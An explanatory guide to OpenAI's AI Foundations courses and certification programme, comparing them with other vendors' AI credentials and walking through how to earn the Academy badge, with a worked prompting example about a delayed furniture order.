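# OpenAI Certifications and the AI Foundations courses

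## What OpenAI launched in December 2025

OpenAI Certifications is a programme of credentials for people who use artificial intelligence at work. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced it in September 2025 and released the first two courses on 9 December 2025. AI Foundations introduces AI tools to workers in any industry, and ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers is a similar introduction for schoolteachers. The courses are meant to teach practical skills and give learners an online record that employers can check.

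OpenAI now has two courses called AI Foundations. The first, launched as a pilot in December 2025, runs inside ChatGPT and was initially open only to people at organisations that had joined a pilot. The second appeared in June 2026 on OpenAI Academy, the company's free training site. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can take the second course, and it earns a badge that OpenAI says is not a certification. Someone who hears about the 2025 launch and looks for the course today will most likely find the Academy version.

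### Who could take the courses

At launch, OpenAI (2025) named eleven partners for the AI Foundations pilot but did not say the list was complete. Nine were companies: the retailers Walmart and Lowe's, the farm-machinery maker John Deere, the consultancies Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, the media group Hearst, the health insurer Elevance Health, the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The other two were the Office of the Governor of Delaware and Choose New Jersey, a non-profit that works to attract business to the state. College students in OpenAI's ChatGPT Lab also got early access. OpenAI began piloting certifications with staff, faculty and students at Arizona State University and the California State University system.

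OpenAI planned to learn from the first partners for a couple of months before opening the course to more people. A year later, access is still limited. Learners take the courses through OpenAI Certified, an app inside ChatGPT that OpenAI offers by invitation only to organisations with an Enterprise or Edu workspace (the ChatGPT accounts it sells to companies and universities).

The teachers' course, by contrast, was open to anyone from the first day, free of charge, on Coursera, an online course company. It takes about five hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* page.

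The partners' commitments varied, and some were still vague when they signed up. In September 2025, Delaware became the first state to join, but its new Office of Workforce Development still had to find pilot sites among schools, colleges and employers, according to Delaware News' *DELAWARE FIRST STATE IN THE NATION TO PARTNER WITH OPENAI ON CERTIFICATION* (2025). Walmart's plan was more definite. Morris (2025), the retailer's chief people officer, promised frontline and office staff free access to a tailored version from 2026 through Walmart Academy, its in-house training programme.

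In February 2026, however, Walmart also announced a free eight-hour course from Google on the fundamentals of AI for its 1.6 million workers in the United States and Canada (Fortune, 2026). An organisation's presence on the partner list therefore shows that it was willing to try OpenAI's course, but not that it preferred the course to a rival's or that many of its people finished it.

### Why OpenAI wanted a credential

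Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, announced the certifications on 4 September, three months before the launch, in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (2025). The post also presented the OpenAI Jobs Platform, a planned hiring service for workers with AI skills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025) reported that the certifications would follow in a few months and the hiring service in 2026.

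Simo described certifications for several levels of AI fluency, from the basics of using AI at work to prompt engineering (writing instructions for an AI model) and "AI-custom jobs", a phrase Simo did not explain. Anyone would be able to prepare in ChatGPT's study mode, which guides learners through problems step by step, and earn a certification without leaving the app. Companies could also build the certifications into their own training.

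Credentials were new for the Academy. In an early FAQ, copied on downes.ca, OpenAI answered "Not at this time" when asked whether the Academy offered certificates or accreditation.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change, one about workers and the other about employers. People kept asking Simo what AI would mean for their jobs, and OpenAI argued in the December launch post that disruption from AI leaves many workers unsure which skills matter or where to begin. It also cited research that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. Simo argued that businesses have little evidence of which candidates are good with AI, and that finding the right person "can be hit-or-miss". A firm needs a reason to trust that a candidate is fluent in AI, whether it hires through OpenAI's platform or elsewhere.

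OpenAI proposed to solve both problems with the same short course, but they are separate problems, and it isn't obvious that one product solves both. A worker who doesn't know what to learn needs a good course, while an employer who doesn't know whom to trust needs a test that people without the skill tend to fail. A course can teach well and still end in a quiz that nearly everyone passes, in which case the employer learns very little from the result.

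Simo wrote about fluency in AI generally, but supported the case by noting that most companies OpenAI talks to want employees who "know how to use our tools". OpenAI sells those tools, so it has a commercial reason to train people that has nothing to do with hiring. That doesn't make the training bad, and much of what people learn about giving ChatGPT clear instructions probably carries over to other chatbots.

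Simo acknowledged in the post that retraining programmes have a mixed record and have not always led to better jobs or higher pay. To address this, she said OpenAI would base the content on what its employer partners said they needed, and teach in a way more likely to build skill than "traditional click-through certifications". Simo said OpenAI had studied what worked in the past, but gave no findings. OpenAI had not yet released any courses when it committed, in the same post, to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030.

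The partners OpenAI named for the December pilots did not include two business associations from the September group, the Texas Association of Business and the Bay Area Council. The new partners were Lowe's, Hearst, Elevance Health, Russell Reynolds Associates, Upwork and Choose New Jersey. The larger change was that the December course went to invited groups, whereas Simo had written in September that "anyone" would be able to prepare and qualify inside ChatGPT.

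### The original design

In the pilot version of AI Foundations, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to serve as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop". A learner practising meeting summaries, for example, would read the explanation, write a request, read the response and get comments on the request, all in one conversation. In most online training, the learner watches a video in one window and later tries the technique in another, usually without feedback.

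To take a course, the learner opens a chat in ChatGPT, selects the OpenAI Certified app from the tools menu and types something like "Show my courses". ChatGPT then fetches the course material from Coursera and sends Coursera a limited record of progress, completion, assessment results and some structured feedback. Some assessments are role-plays, and for these the record may include a score and a short AI-generated summary of how the learner did. Coursera does not receive the learner's chat history. To get the credential, the learner has to finish the course requirements, which include a final assessment and surveys at the start and end of the course.

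OpenAI planned the credential in two steps. Learners who finished AI Foundations would earn what the company called a certification, "verifying that they have job-ready AI skills". They could then take further courses and complete a hands-on project towards a full OpenAI Certification, a broader award meant to show those skills in real-world settings. *OpenAI's New AI Foundations Course Promises 'Job-Ready' Skills and Credential* (Ticong, 2025) also describes the first award as counting towards the second.

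The project matters because it is the only part of the scheme in which a learner would have to produce work for somebody to judge. OpenAI mentioned it only briefly in the launch post and did not say what it would involve, who would mark it or when it would be available.

### Certificates, badges and certifications

OpenAI uses the word "certification" for the first step more loosely than the testing profession does, which affects what an employer can conclude from the award.

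A course certificate records that someone finished a course and, sometimes, that they passed a test on its content. For example, an office worker might receive one after a one-day spreadsheet workshop.

A digital badge is a small image that represents one particular achievement, like a Scout's swimming badge. It links to an online record of who earned it, who issued it and what for. A badge doesn't indicate difficulty, since an issuer can award one for an hour's webinar or a hard professional exam, so the useful information is in the linked record.

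A certification is a credential for meeting a defined standard of competence, and its assessment is usually separate from any one course. For example, Microsoft sets the exam for Azure AI Fundamentals, an entry-level certification with the exam code AI-901, and publishes a guide to what the exam covers. *Pass the Microsoft Azure AI Fundamentals (AI-901) Certification Exam* (Carnes, 2026) introduces a preparation course from a separate organisation, freeCodeCamp, with an instructor from a third, ExamPro. Candidates take the same exam whichever course they use to prepare.

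OpenAI awards a badge to learners who complete the Academy version of AI Foundations and score at least 80% on its assessment. Learners who do the same for every course in a set group earn a pathway certificate. OpenAI says that neither award is a certification and that neither guarantees eligibility for a future one.

The pilot version is harder to classify. OpenAI called its award a certification, but learners earn it by taking OpenAI's own course and passing a final assessment, which makes it closer to a course certificate with a test. The full OpenAI Certification would be closer to a certification in the usual sense because it includes a project, though as OpenAI described it, learners would still go through OpenAI's courses. The value of either kind of award depends on its assessment, so a demanding course certificate can be worth more than an easy certification.

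### What Coursera, ETS and Credly do

OpenAI wrote that three outside organisations would help its courses and certifications meet high standards of learning design and "psychometric rigor". Psychometrics is the study of how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. The three organisations have quite different businesses, and two of them have much clearer roles in OpenAI's work than the third.

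Coursera provides the OpenAI Certified app, hosts the teachers' course, and requires every learner who uses the app to have a Coursera account. In *Helping educators build AI confidence with OpenAI's new ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, Coursera also claims a "critical role" in maintaining the standard of the courses and certifications.

ETS is the testing organisation behind the TOEFL English test and the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. It delivers more than 50 million assessments a year, according to Sevak's *Reimagining Assessment for the Age of AI* (2025). It also sells services to certification programmes. ETS's *Certification Assessment Solutions* describes these services as secure delivery and exam design that will stand up to challenge. An employer would want that expertise behind a credential like this one. But OpenAI's launch post mentions ETS only together with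 the other two and doesn't specify whether ETS wrote questions, set pass marks, checked results or only gave advice, so ETS's name is at most weak evidence about the quality of the test.

When a learner in the OpenAI Certified app earns a credential, OpenAI issues it through Coursera. Credly, part of the education company Pearson, distributes the credential and keeps an online record that the learner can show to an employer. Credly is involved only after the assessment, so its record confirms that the credential is genuine but doesn't show how much the holder had to know.

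A company called Gradual hosts the Academy's courses, and Accredible, a competitor of Credly, issues its badges. Employers can therefore quickly tell the two AI Foundations courses apart. A credential on Credly should come from the invitation-only app, and a badge on Accredible should come from the free course.

### Timeline

- 23 September 2024: OpenAI (2024) announces the Academy, at first for developers and mission-driven organisations, starting in low- and middle-income countries.
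- 25 March 2025: OpenAI (2025) opens a free public Academy website for a wider audience, including students, job-seekers and small-business owners.
- 4 September 2025: Simo announces OpenAI Certifications, and Delaware becomes the first state to join.
- 9 December 2025: OpenAI starts the AI Foundations pilots inside ChatGPT and opens ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers on Coursera.
- 12 June 2026: OpenAI (2026) releases three free Academy courses with certificates of completion, among them the second AI Foundations.
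- 21 September 2026: OpenAI expands the Academy's role-based learning paths, with badges for scores of 80% or more, as reported by Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*.
- 23 September 2026: OpenAI reports that over 4 million people have engaged with Academy content and pilots a scheme for local trainers, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026).
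- 16 November 2026: OpenAI and The King's Trust, a British youth charity, launch a £1 million partnership to teach AI skills to up to 25,000 young people.
- December 2026: The OpenAI Certified app remains invitation-only, while the Academy version of AI Foundations is free to anyone with a ChatGPT account.

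## Choosing a course and a credential

For most people, an employer or university effectively decides which of OpenAI's two AI Foundations courses they take. If the organisation has an invitation to the OpenAI Certified app, its people can earn a credential that OpenAI issues through Credly. Everyone else can take the free Academy version and earn a badge through Accredible. People can also choose between the Academy's fourteen courses and what other companies offer, mainly Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

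### Two routes with one name

Individuals can't apply for the OpenAI Certified app. An organisation with an Enterprise or Edu workspace asks its OpenAI account representative for an invitation, and each learner then needs Credly and Coursera accounts. OpenAI says on the app's help page that eligible learners "may receive an OpenAI-issued credential", but doesn't list the available courses there. Anyone with an invitation should ask which courses it covers, and whether the award is a certification, before planning around it.

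The Academy has no such barrier, and people can take its courses with or without an employer's involvement.

The shared name is confusing because the certification OpenAI promised in its launch post was for the pilot version inside ChatGPT, not the Academy course. The post is still online, and someone who reads it before taking the Academy course will reasonably expect a certification at the end. But OpenAI says on its Academy help page that neither badges nor pathway certificates are certifications.

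OpenAI also gives no assurance there that either award will count towards a later certification, so people may have to start again. It makes sense to take an Academy course for what it teaches and for the badge as it stands, but not as a step towards a better credential.

The Academy's own award has also changed. In June 2026 OpenAI gave a certificate of completion, and now it gives a badge. So "completed OpenAI's AI Foundations" on a CV could refer to any of three awards.

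For someone who can take either version, the one in the app is probably the better choice. It offers practice and feedback inside ChatGPT, and its credential at least belongs to the certification programme. But it isn't worth waiting for an invitation, because OpenAI gives no date for opening the app to individuals and the Academy course takes little more than an hour.

### The Academy's fourteen courses

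Eleven of the fourteen courses count towards a pathway certificate. The other three stand alone and earn only a badge each.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with some independence. Learners practise delegating to an agent in ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product. Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software. The API lets a company's own programs send requests to OpenAI's models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents, then gives them to the model to base its answer on.

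The lengths and products below come from the help page. The audiences are based on the descriptions there and in OpenAI's deployment guide for organisations.

| Pathway | Course | Audience | Minutes | Product taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | AI Foundations | People new to AI, or strengthening the basics | 60–75 | ChatGPT |
| Foundations | Applied AI Foundations | People with recurring tasks to improve | 75–90 | ChatGPT |
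| Foundations | Agents and Workflows | People ready to delegate structured work | 75–90 | ChatGPT Work |
| Codex | Get Started with Codex | Developers new to Codex | 80 | Codex |
| Codex | Extend Codex Workflows | Developers setting up shared ways of working | 90 | Codex |
| Codex | Scale Codex Across Governed Teams and Systems | Teams running several Codex tasks in parallel | 100 | Codex |
| API | Scope AI Solutions | Technical teams deciding what to build | 30 | OpenAI API |
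| API | Evaluate AI Applications | Developers testing an AI product | 70 | OpenAI API |
| API | Design and Build Agentic Systems | Developers building agents | 110 | OpenAI API |
| API | Build with Retrieval-Augmented Generation | Developers whose product answers from documents | 100 | OpenAI API |
| API | Optimize AI Application Performance | Teams with a product already in use | 30 | OpenAI API |
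| None | AI Leadership | People responsible for AI strategy and adoption | 180 | No single product |
| None | AI for Educators | School and university teachers | 45 | ChatGPT |
| None | AI for College Students | College students | 45 | ChatGPT |

OpenAI estimates that the Foundations pathway takes three and a half to four and a quarter hours, the Codex pathway four and a half hours, and the API pathway five hours and forty minutes. By its estimates, all fourteen courses together would take 18 or 19 hours. The actual time depends on how many of the exercises a learner does. Stanford's *OpenAI*, a guide to the Foundations pathway for people at the university, also lists that pathway at about four hours.

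Stanford advises taking the three Foundations courses in order because each assumes knowledge of the one before. In its deployment guide, OpenAI lets people with relevant experience start with whichever course suits them. The starting point hardly matters for anyone who wants the pathway certificate, which requires all three courses. Someone who already writes detailed instructions for ChatGPT and checks the answers could reasonably start with Applied AI Foundations, and would lose about an hour at most if they had to go back to an earlier course.

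Thirteen of the fourteen courses focus on an OpenAI product. This matters more in the Codex pathway, which mostly teaches the tool itself, than in AI Foundations, where much of the advice also applies to other chatbots. Blake notes that the API isn't free even when the courses are, so developers should expect to pay for what they build with it.

Teachers can also take ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, the Coursera course from the 2025 launch. It takes about five hours, far longer than AI for Educators, and covers ChatGPT itself in more depth. AI for Educators is better for someone who has one free period and wants to plan a lesson with AI. It also suits university staff better, since OpenAI built the Coursera course for schoolteachers.

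### What other companies offer

Google has two courses on Coursera that compete directly with the Foundations pathway. According to Google, *Google AI Essentials* has five modules, takes under five hours and costs US$49 a month in the United States and Canada after a seven-day free trial. The Google AI Professional Certificate is longer, but Google gives conflicting figures for its length. On Coursera, Google advertises eight hours for the whole programme, but the lengths of the eight courses add up to thirteen hours. Google's Canadian site still lists seven courses of about an hour each, at the same monthly price.

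Thirteen hours is the safer figure to plan for. Learners do more than 20 activities and build a small app, so they have some work to show an employer. They also get three months of Google AI Pro, a paid subscription, at no extra cost. The certificate may earn credit at some American colleges, although each college decides for itself. Nearly all the practice uses Google's tools, such as the Gemini chatbot and Google Sheets.

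The remaining alternatives are mostly proctored exams, in which someone supervises the candidate at a test centre or online. Unlike a course fee, the exam fee covers only the test, so candidates have to prepare separately, often with free material from the company that offers the exam.

AWS has one exam on its technology and another for business staff. The AI Practitioner exam is for people who are familiar with AI on AWS's cloud platform but don't necessarily build anything there. The AI Business Strategist exam covers investment, governance and adoption. AWS states that this exam "does not assess AWS services knowledge", but it wants candidates to have a general awareness of what its AI services offer, so the exam is not completely vendor-neutral.

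Google Cloud's *Generative AI Leader* is also for people in any job, with or without technical experience. One of its four subject areas is Google Cloud's own products.

Microsoft ties its exams more closely to its products. It expects candidates for AI Business Professional to have used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook. AI Transformation Leader is the equivalent for managers and also covers Microsoft's cloud AI services. Azure AI Fundamentals is for technical beginners. According to Microsoft's *Exam AI-901*, 55–60% of the assessment covers building with Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI applications, and candidates also have to follow Python code examples.

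Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also offers paid exams at four levels. According to *AI Certification 2026* (Aleinikov, 2026), only staff of Anthropic's partner companies can take them. That rules them out for most readers.

| Credential | Cost | Time | Supervised exam | Expiry | Dependence on one company's products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI AI Foundations badge | Free | 60–75 minutes | No | None given | Some (ChatGPT) |
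| OpenAI Foundations pathway certificate | Free | 3.5–4.25 hours | No | None given | Some (ChatGPT) |
| Google AI Essentials | $49 a month after a free week | Under 5 hours | No | None given | Some (Gemini) |
| Google AI Professional Certificate | $49 a month after a free week | 8–13 hours | No | None given | High |
| Google Cloud Generative AI Leader | $99 | 90-minute exam | Yes | 3 years | Some |
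| Microsoft AI Business Professional | Varies by country, about $99 | 45-minute exam | Yes | Check before booking | High |
| Microsoft AI Transformation Leader | Varies by country | 45-minute exam | Yes | Check before booking | High |
| Microsoft Azure AI Fundamentals | Varies by country | Exam | Yes | Never | High |
| AWS AI Practitioner | $100 | 90-minute exam | Yes | 3 years | High |
| AWS AI Business Strategist | $50 in beta, then $100 | 170-minute exam | Yes | None given | Low |

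The exam times exclude preparation, so a 45-minute exam is not a quicker option than a four-hour course. Microsoft's prices depend on where the candidate takes the exam. The $99 price for AI Business Professional comes from a training company's page, *Microsoft Certified*.

Microsoft's fundamentals certifications, including Azure AI Fundamentals, don't expire, as Sharp (2026) explained on the company's question-and-answer site. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs) about renewal* says that certifications for particular job roles expire after a year and that renewal is free. Candidates for the two business exams should check which rule applies.

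An expiry date on a credential is useful to employers because AI products change quickly, though it is a nuisance for the holder. Someone who passed a test on ChatGPT in 2026 may know little about the version in use in 2029. AWS asks AI Practitioner holders to pass the latest exam, or a more advanced one, within three years. Google Cloud lets people renew by completing set courses or skill badges, but the renewal lasts only one year.

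Aleinikov counts only exams that people pay for, take under supervision and can fail, because he thinks a completion certificate proves only attendance. This rule is sensible for someone who has to prove a skill to a stranger, but too strict for someone who mainly wants to learn. It also excludes Academy badges, which require a passing score but no supervision.

The AWS business exam is a better choice than Google's Generative AI Leader for candidates who don't want to study a vendor's products. Aleinikov describes both exams as deliberately avoiding products, but Google Cloud's own list of exam topics doesn't support that description of its exam.

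### An office worker with no budget

The Academy version of AI Foundations is the obvious place to start because it is free and takes about an hour. Applied AI Foundations is the natural next course for someone whose job includes a weekly task, such as a sales report. Agents and Workflows can wait until they have a process worth delegating.

The main drawback is that learners practice in ChatGPT. An employee whose company provides only Copilot or Gemini will have to adapt some of what they learn, and should check the company's rules before putting work documents into a personal ChatGPT account.

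Google AI Essentials suits people who want more teaching and a slower start. It takes under five hours, so a learner who finishes and cancels within the seven-day trial might pay nothing. Anyone who forgets to cancel will be charged $49, and learners may want to check first that Coursera will issue the certificate before the trial ends. The Google AI Professional Certificate offers much more practice, but fitting its thirteen hours into the trial week is a lot alongside a full-time job.

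Employees should ask what their organisation already pays for before settling for the free options. It may have an invitation to the OpenAI Certified app or cover an exam fee. *Microsoft AI Business Professional (AB-730)* (Doyle and O'Reilly, 2026) describes one British apprenticeship in which the training provider pays for the Microsoft exam and apprentices prepare with Microsoft's free materials.

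### A developer

Developers can usually skip AI Foundations. The Codex pathway is for people who want an AI agent to help write and review their code, and the API pathway is for people building a product that uses an AI model. Many developers do both, which together take about ten hours.

The API pathway will probably stay useful longer than the Codex pathway. Its exercises use OpenAI's models, but its methods for testing an AI product and finding the right documents for it also work with other companies' models. The Codex pathway is more specific to its tool, so its four and a half hours are reasonable for a team that has already chosen Codex but hard to justify for anyone else. A developer short on time could take only Evaluate AI Applications, which lasts 70 minutes and covers how to tell whether a change has made the answers worse, a problem for every AI product.

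A developer who wants a supervised exam has to choose another provider, and the best choice depends mostly on which cloud platform the employer uses. Azure AI Fundamentals is a reasonable first exam for a junior developer at a company that uses Microsoft's cloud. More experienced developers can go straight to the Azure AI Apps and Agents Developer Associate exam, which Microsoft lists as generally available.

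The AWS AI Practitioner exam is a poorer fit because AWS designed it for people who may never build anything. AWS recommends its Machine Learning Engineer certification to people pursuing a career in AI. These exams take more preparation than an Academy course, and much of that preparation covers one vendor's services, which is a drawback for a developer who expects to change platforms.

### A manager

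AI Leadership is the longest Academy course, at three hours, and the only one that doesn't focus on an OpenAI product. Managers work through one real initiative, decide who will own it and how to govern it, and finish with a draft strategy. They earn only a badge, but for someone who has to present a plan next month, the draft is more useful than a certificate. Because OpenAI benefits when organisations adopt more AI, a manager may want a second opinion from someone with no financial interest in the project before deciding whether it should go ahead.

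A manager who needs formal evidence, for a promotion or for clients, can choose from three supervised exams. The AWS AI Business Strategist exam best suits someone whose company might change suppliers, because it does not cover AWS services. It is also the cheapest while in beta, at $50.

The beta has disadvantages. It has 85 questions and lasts almost three hours, AWS is still testing the questions, and the official practice exam isn't available yet. AWS also recommends six months of experience working with or alongside AI projects.

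Google Cloud's exam is shorter, has no prerequisites and comes with free sample questions, but candidates have to learn about some of Google's products. Microsoft's AI Transformation Leader makes sense mainly for managers who are introducing Copilot, because two of its three subject areas cover Microsoft's apps and services.

Managers who have hardly used AI themselves should take AI Foundations first, whatever they do next, because it is hard to judge where a tool will save a team time until you have tried it on your own work.

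### A job seeker who needs a supervised exam

OpenAI has no suitable credential for a job seeker whose prospective employer asks for a proctored exam. Individuals cannot book an OpenAI certification exam, as Aleinikov points out, and an Academy badge won't meet the employer's requirement. AI Foundations can still help as free preparation in the basics, but the job seeker should then choose another provider's exam and study from its official guide.

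The software that employers use is the best guide to which exam to choose. For administrative and office jobs at companies that use Microsoft 365, AI Business Professional most closely matches the daily work. It costs about the same as its rivals, and a candidate who fails can try again after 24 hours. However, Microsoft offers it only in English, and people without access to Copilot will find it difficult to get the experience expected of candidates.

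Google's Generative AI Leader is a better general choice for people who don't know where they will end up working. It costs $99, lasts three years and is available in English, Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese. AWS AI Practitioner costs $100 and is available in more languages, including Arabic, Korean and French. It suits people who want to work with cloud computing, whether in engineering, sales or support, but AWS tells newcomers to IT to take an introductory cloud course first.

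All of these cost money that an unemployed person may not have, so it makes sense to read twenty or so adverts for the target job before paying. If none of them asks for an AI certification, the free courses are the better first step. It is better to register for a Microsoft exam with a personal account, because candidates who use a work or school account lose their exam records when they leave the organisation, and Microsoft cannot recover them.

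## Taking AI Foundations and earning the badge

The Academy version of AI Foundations takes 60 to 75 minutes and assumes no technical background. Learners need a ChatGPT account and a task from their own job. According to Stanford University IT's course description, *AI Foundations*, each learner picks something they do every week and works through it in ChatGPT during the course. OpenAI intends this to be routine work, such as drafting, summarising, planning or preparing for meetings.

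It helps to choose the task before starting, ideally one that involves nothing confidential and that the learner knows well enough to spot a wrong answer. Last month's team update would be suitable, but with an unfamiliar tax question the learner couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had got it right.

### What the course teaches

The course covers the basics of AI, writing clear prompts (the requests a user types), adding useful context, checking the output and using AI responsibly. OpenAI's website also has short lessons on the same subjects, which are separate from the course but give a fair idea of the advice to expect.

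Learning the basics of how ChatGPT works is useful mainly because they explain its mistakes. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and generate language. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) explains that its answers follow patterns in the training data, so they can be wrong or out of date. Someone who asks about parental-leave rules might get last year's, stated as confidently as a correct answer. OpenAI recommends turning on web search for anything recent, then opening the links to check them.

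OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) recommends that a prompt state the task, give the background and describe the ideal answer. One example starts as "Explain machine learning." The best version asks for an analogy with learning a skill such as cooking, in under 100 words and three short paragraphs, without technical terms. Much of the improvement comes from the user deciding what they want.

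OpenAI's lists of what belongs in a prompt vary. Its video for journalists gives six parts (role, task, context, output, limits and check). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that a later guide for everyday users has only four (goal, context, output and boundaries). All four are optional, and a short prompt is often enough. Someone who wants a sentence reworded can just ask, and save the longer prompt for work where a poor answer would waste time or embarrass them.

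For responsible use, OpenAI advises people to put their employer's AI rules ahead of its own suggestions, consult a qualified expert on legal, medical and financial questions, and get everyone's agreement before using ChatGPT to record a meeting. It also suggests keeping links to conversations if an employer or school expects people to disclose their use of AI.

### A worked example: the late chairs

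*This example is an illustration, not text from the course.*

Suppose an employee at an office-furniture company has to tell a customer that her chairs will be late. The employee types into ChatGPT, "Write an email to a customer about a late order." The email will probably be polite and well organised. But ChatGPT has no information about the order, the new delivery date or what the company can offer, so it can only leave blanks or guess, and the employee then has to rewrite most of the email.

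A better request gives the purpose, the audience, the facts and the limits:

> Draft an email to a customer whose order will be late. I want her to choose between waiting and taking a substitute. She manages the office of a small dental practice, has bought from us twice before and doesn't know about the delay yet.
>
> She ordered six blue chairs for delivery on 8 December. Our supplier now expects to send them to us on 15 December, and we would need two more working days to deliver them. We have the same chair in grey, at the same price, and could deliver six on 9 December.
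>
> Keep it under 120 words and apologise once. Don't offer a discount or promise a date for the blue chairs. Leave her name blank. If you need a fact I haven't given you, ask me for it.

The request takes a few minutes to write, but the employee would need the same facts to write the email without AI. It leaves out the customer's name and order number, which the employee can add to the email afterwards. The employee should still check that company rules allow the remaining details in ChatGPT.

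Suppose ChatGPT writes an email telling the customer that her blue chairs "will arrive on 17 December". The date is calculated correctly, since 17 December 2026 is two working days after the 15th. But the supplier only expects to meet that date, and the employee had asked ChatGPT not to make a promise. If the delivery is delayed again, the company will have to apologise twice. The employee should change the sentence to say that the chairs are likely to arrive in the second half of the following week, or give another estimate that the company is confident in.

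The employee should then compare the quantity, colours, price and dates with the order record and the supplier's message. Comparing them only with the prompt would miss any mistake the employee made while typing it. The employee should also look for offers nobody authorised, such as free delivery next time, and read the email once as the customer would.

The last check is for anything missing from the email, since people often realize what they should have asked for only when they read the first answer. The customer needs a deadline for choosing, because the company can't deliver grey chairs on 9 December if she replies on the 10th. The employee never gave ChatGPT a deadline, so the email may well lack one, and a one-line follow-up can add it.

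The Decoder reports that OpenAI's later guide suggests asking ChatGPT to check its own output when the work is important, for example whether every action item has an owner and a deadline. That could catch the missing deadline here, but it couldn't confirm that the supplier's date is still correct, so somebody would have to ask the supplier.

### From enrolment to badge

Two similar terms on the Academy site cause confusion. A *learning path* is the page that brings together one course and its assessment, whereas a *pathway* is a group of courses. To get the badge for AI Foundations, a learner has to complete its learning path, which OpenAI describes in these steps:

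1. Sign in to OpenAI Academy with the ChatGPT account that should hold the badge.
2. Select "Courses" in the sidebar, find AI Foundations and select "Go to course". The learning path opens.
3. Select "Enroll now" if the button appears.
4. Open the course and work through it. At the prompt, select "Complete now", not "Maybe later".
5. Go back to the learning path, open the assessment and score at least 80%, retaking it if necessary. Select "Complete now" again at the prompt.
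6. Return to the learning path and select its own completion button, even if it already shows 100%.
7. Look for the badge from Accredible, which uses the email address attached to the Academy account.

The first step, choosing an account, needs the most thought because it is the hardest to undo. The Academy ties progress and badges to one email address, and learners can't link or merge accounts once they have started a course. A work address is a poor choice for someone who wants to keep the badge after changing jobs, but a personal ChatGPT account may be the wrong place for work documents. Stanford, for example, says its ChatGPT Edu service is approved for high-risk data, including health information. That approval wouldn't extend to an employee's private account.

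One possible compromise is to sign in to the Academy with a personal account and do the exercises in the employer's version of ChatGPT, using a separate browser. Employees whose company wants to track completions should ask which account to use before they start.

Learners may also expect a certificate, because OpenAI's overview of the Academy still advertises a "completion certificate" for its courses. But completing AI Foundations alone now earns only a badge.

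### When the badge doesn't arrive

A missing badge usually means that the Academy hasn't recorded one of the steps. The learning path is the best place to start looking.

| What the learner sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The learning path shows 100%, but there is no badge | The learner never marked the path itself complete | Select the path's completion button |
| The course and assessment are both complete, but the path still shows "Enroll now" | The learner did them outside the path | Enrol in the path, check that the work has carried over, then mark the path complete |
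| The course is complete, but there is no assessment result | The learner skipped the assessment, which is optional for people who don't want a badge | Open the assessment from the learning path and pass it |
| The learner has passed the assessment, but the course is unfinished | The learner went straight to the questions | Finish the course and mark it complete |
| The learner has reached the end of an activity, but it still appears incomplete | The learner selected "Maybe later" | Reopen the activity and select "Complete now" if the prompt returns |
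| Earlier progress has disappeared | The learner has signed in with a different account | Sign out and try the other account |

Learners can easily end up outside the learning path, because the assessment has its own page with an "Enroll" button that enrols them only in the assessment. Selecting the course title on the "Learning Path" card, below the banner on that page, opens the learning path's page.

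Switching accounts between the course and the assessment causes more trouble, because the learner can't combine the results. Someone who finishes the course with a personal account and passes the assessment with a work account has only half of what the badge requires in each. The quickest solution is probably to retake the assessment with the personal account, because the assessment is much shorter than the course.

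If none of this works, the right support team depends on the problem. Gradual (support@gradual.com), which runs the course site, handles trouble signing in or enrolling, lost or incorrect progress, and courses that don't appear or won't load. Accredible (support@accredible.com) handles missing badges, name changes on badges, and problems viewing or sharing them. OpenAI Support also accepts questions about missing badges and certificates.

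A learner with no badge should therefore check the learning path before contacting anyone. If the path is complete, the learner should contact Accredible. If finished work is missing from the path, Gradual has to correct the progress record first. Either team will need the course name and the email address the learner used for the course.

### Applied AI Foundations

AI Foundations teaches people to do one task better with ChatGPT, while Applied AI Foundations teaches them to do a recurring task the same way each time. Stanford University IT's *Applied AI Foundations* describes learners breaking a process they repeat into steps and deciding where AI helps at each one.

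The furniture company, for instance, might have a dozen late orders every Friday. Someone has to find them, confirm the new dates, look for substitutes, and write and send the emails. ChatGPT can help with the writing, and perhaps with sorting the orders if the company can export a list. Confirming a date with a supplier may still take a phone call. A sensible plan would be to make that call before drafting the emails, and to have a person read each one before it goes out.

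Learners also choose the inputs, models and tools for their plan, and weigh quality against speed and cost. The company might use a fast model for routine delays and a more capable one when a customer has already complained. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's guide recommends refining the prompt for a recurring task by hand before automating it, since here a bad prompt could send the same badly written sentence to twelve customers.

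Learners finish the course with a plan for a workflow, which they still have to test at work. For many office workers, this will be the more valuable of the first two courses, because a small improvement to a weekly task helps every week. People whose work varies from day to day will gain less.

### Agents and Workflows

In Agents and Workflows, learners give a structured task to an agent in ChatGPT Work. They provide context, define the output, and set boundaries and checkpoints. They then review the result and improve the instructions for next time. ChatGPT Work can use multiple apps and files, work on a project for hours, and produce finished Word or Excel documents.

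This makes the limits in a prompt more important. A bad draft in an ordinary chat does no harm until somebody copies it into an email, but an agent with access to the company's email account could send it. One example in OpenAI's guide is "Prepare the message as a draft. Don't send it." The furniture company might add that the agent must ask before offering a substitute at a different price.

For practice, learners download a sample project brief for onboarding (setting up) a new customer, according to Stanford University IT's *Agents and Workflows*. The sample lets them experiment without exposing real customer data, but they have to adapt the method to their own jobs afterwards. A learner who already has a plan from Applied AI Foundations could try the method on that plan next.

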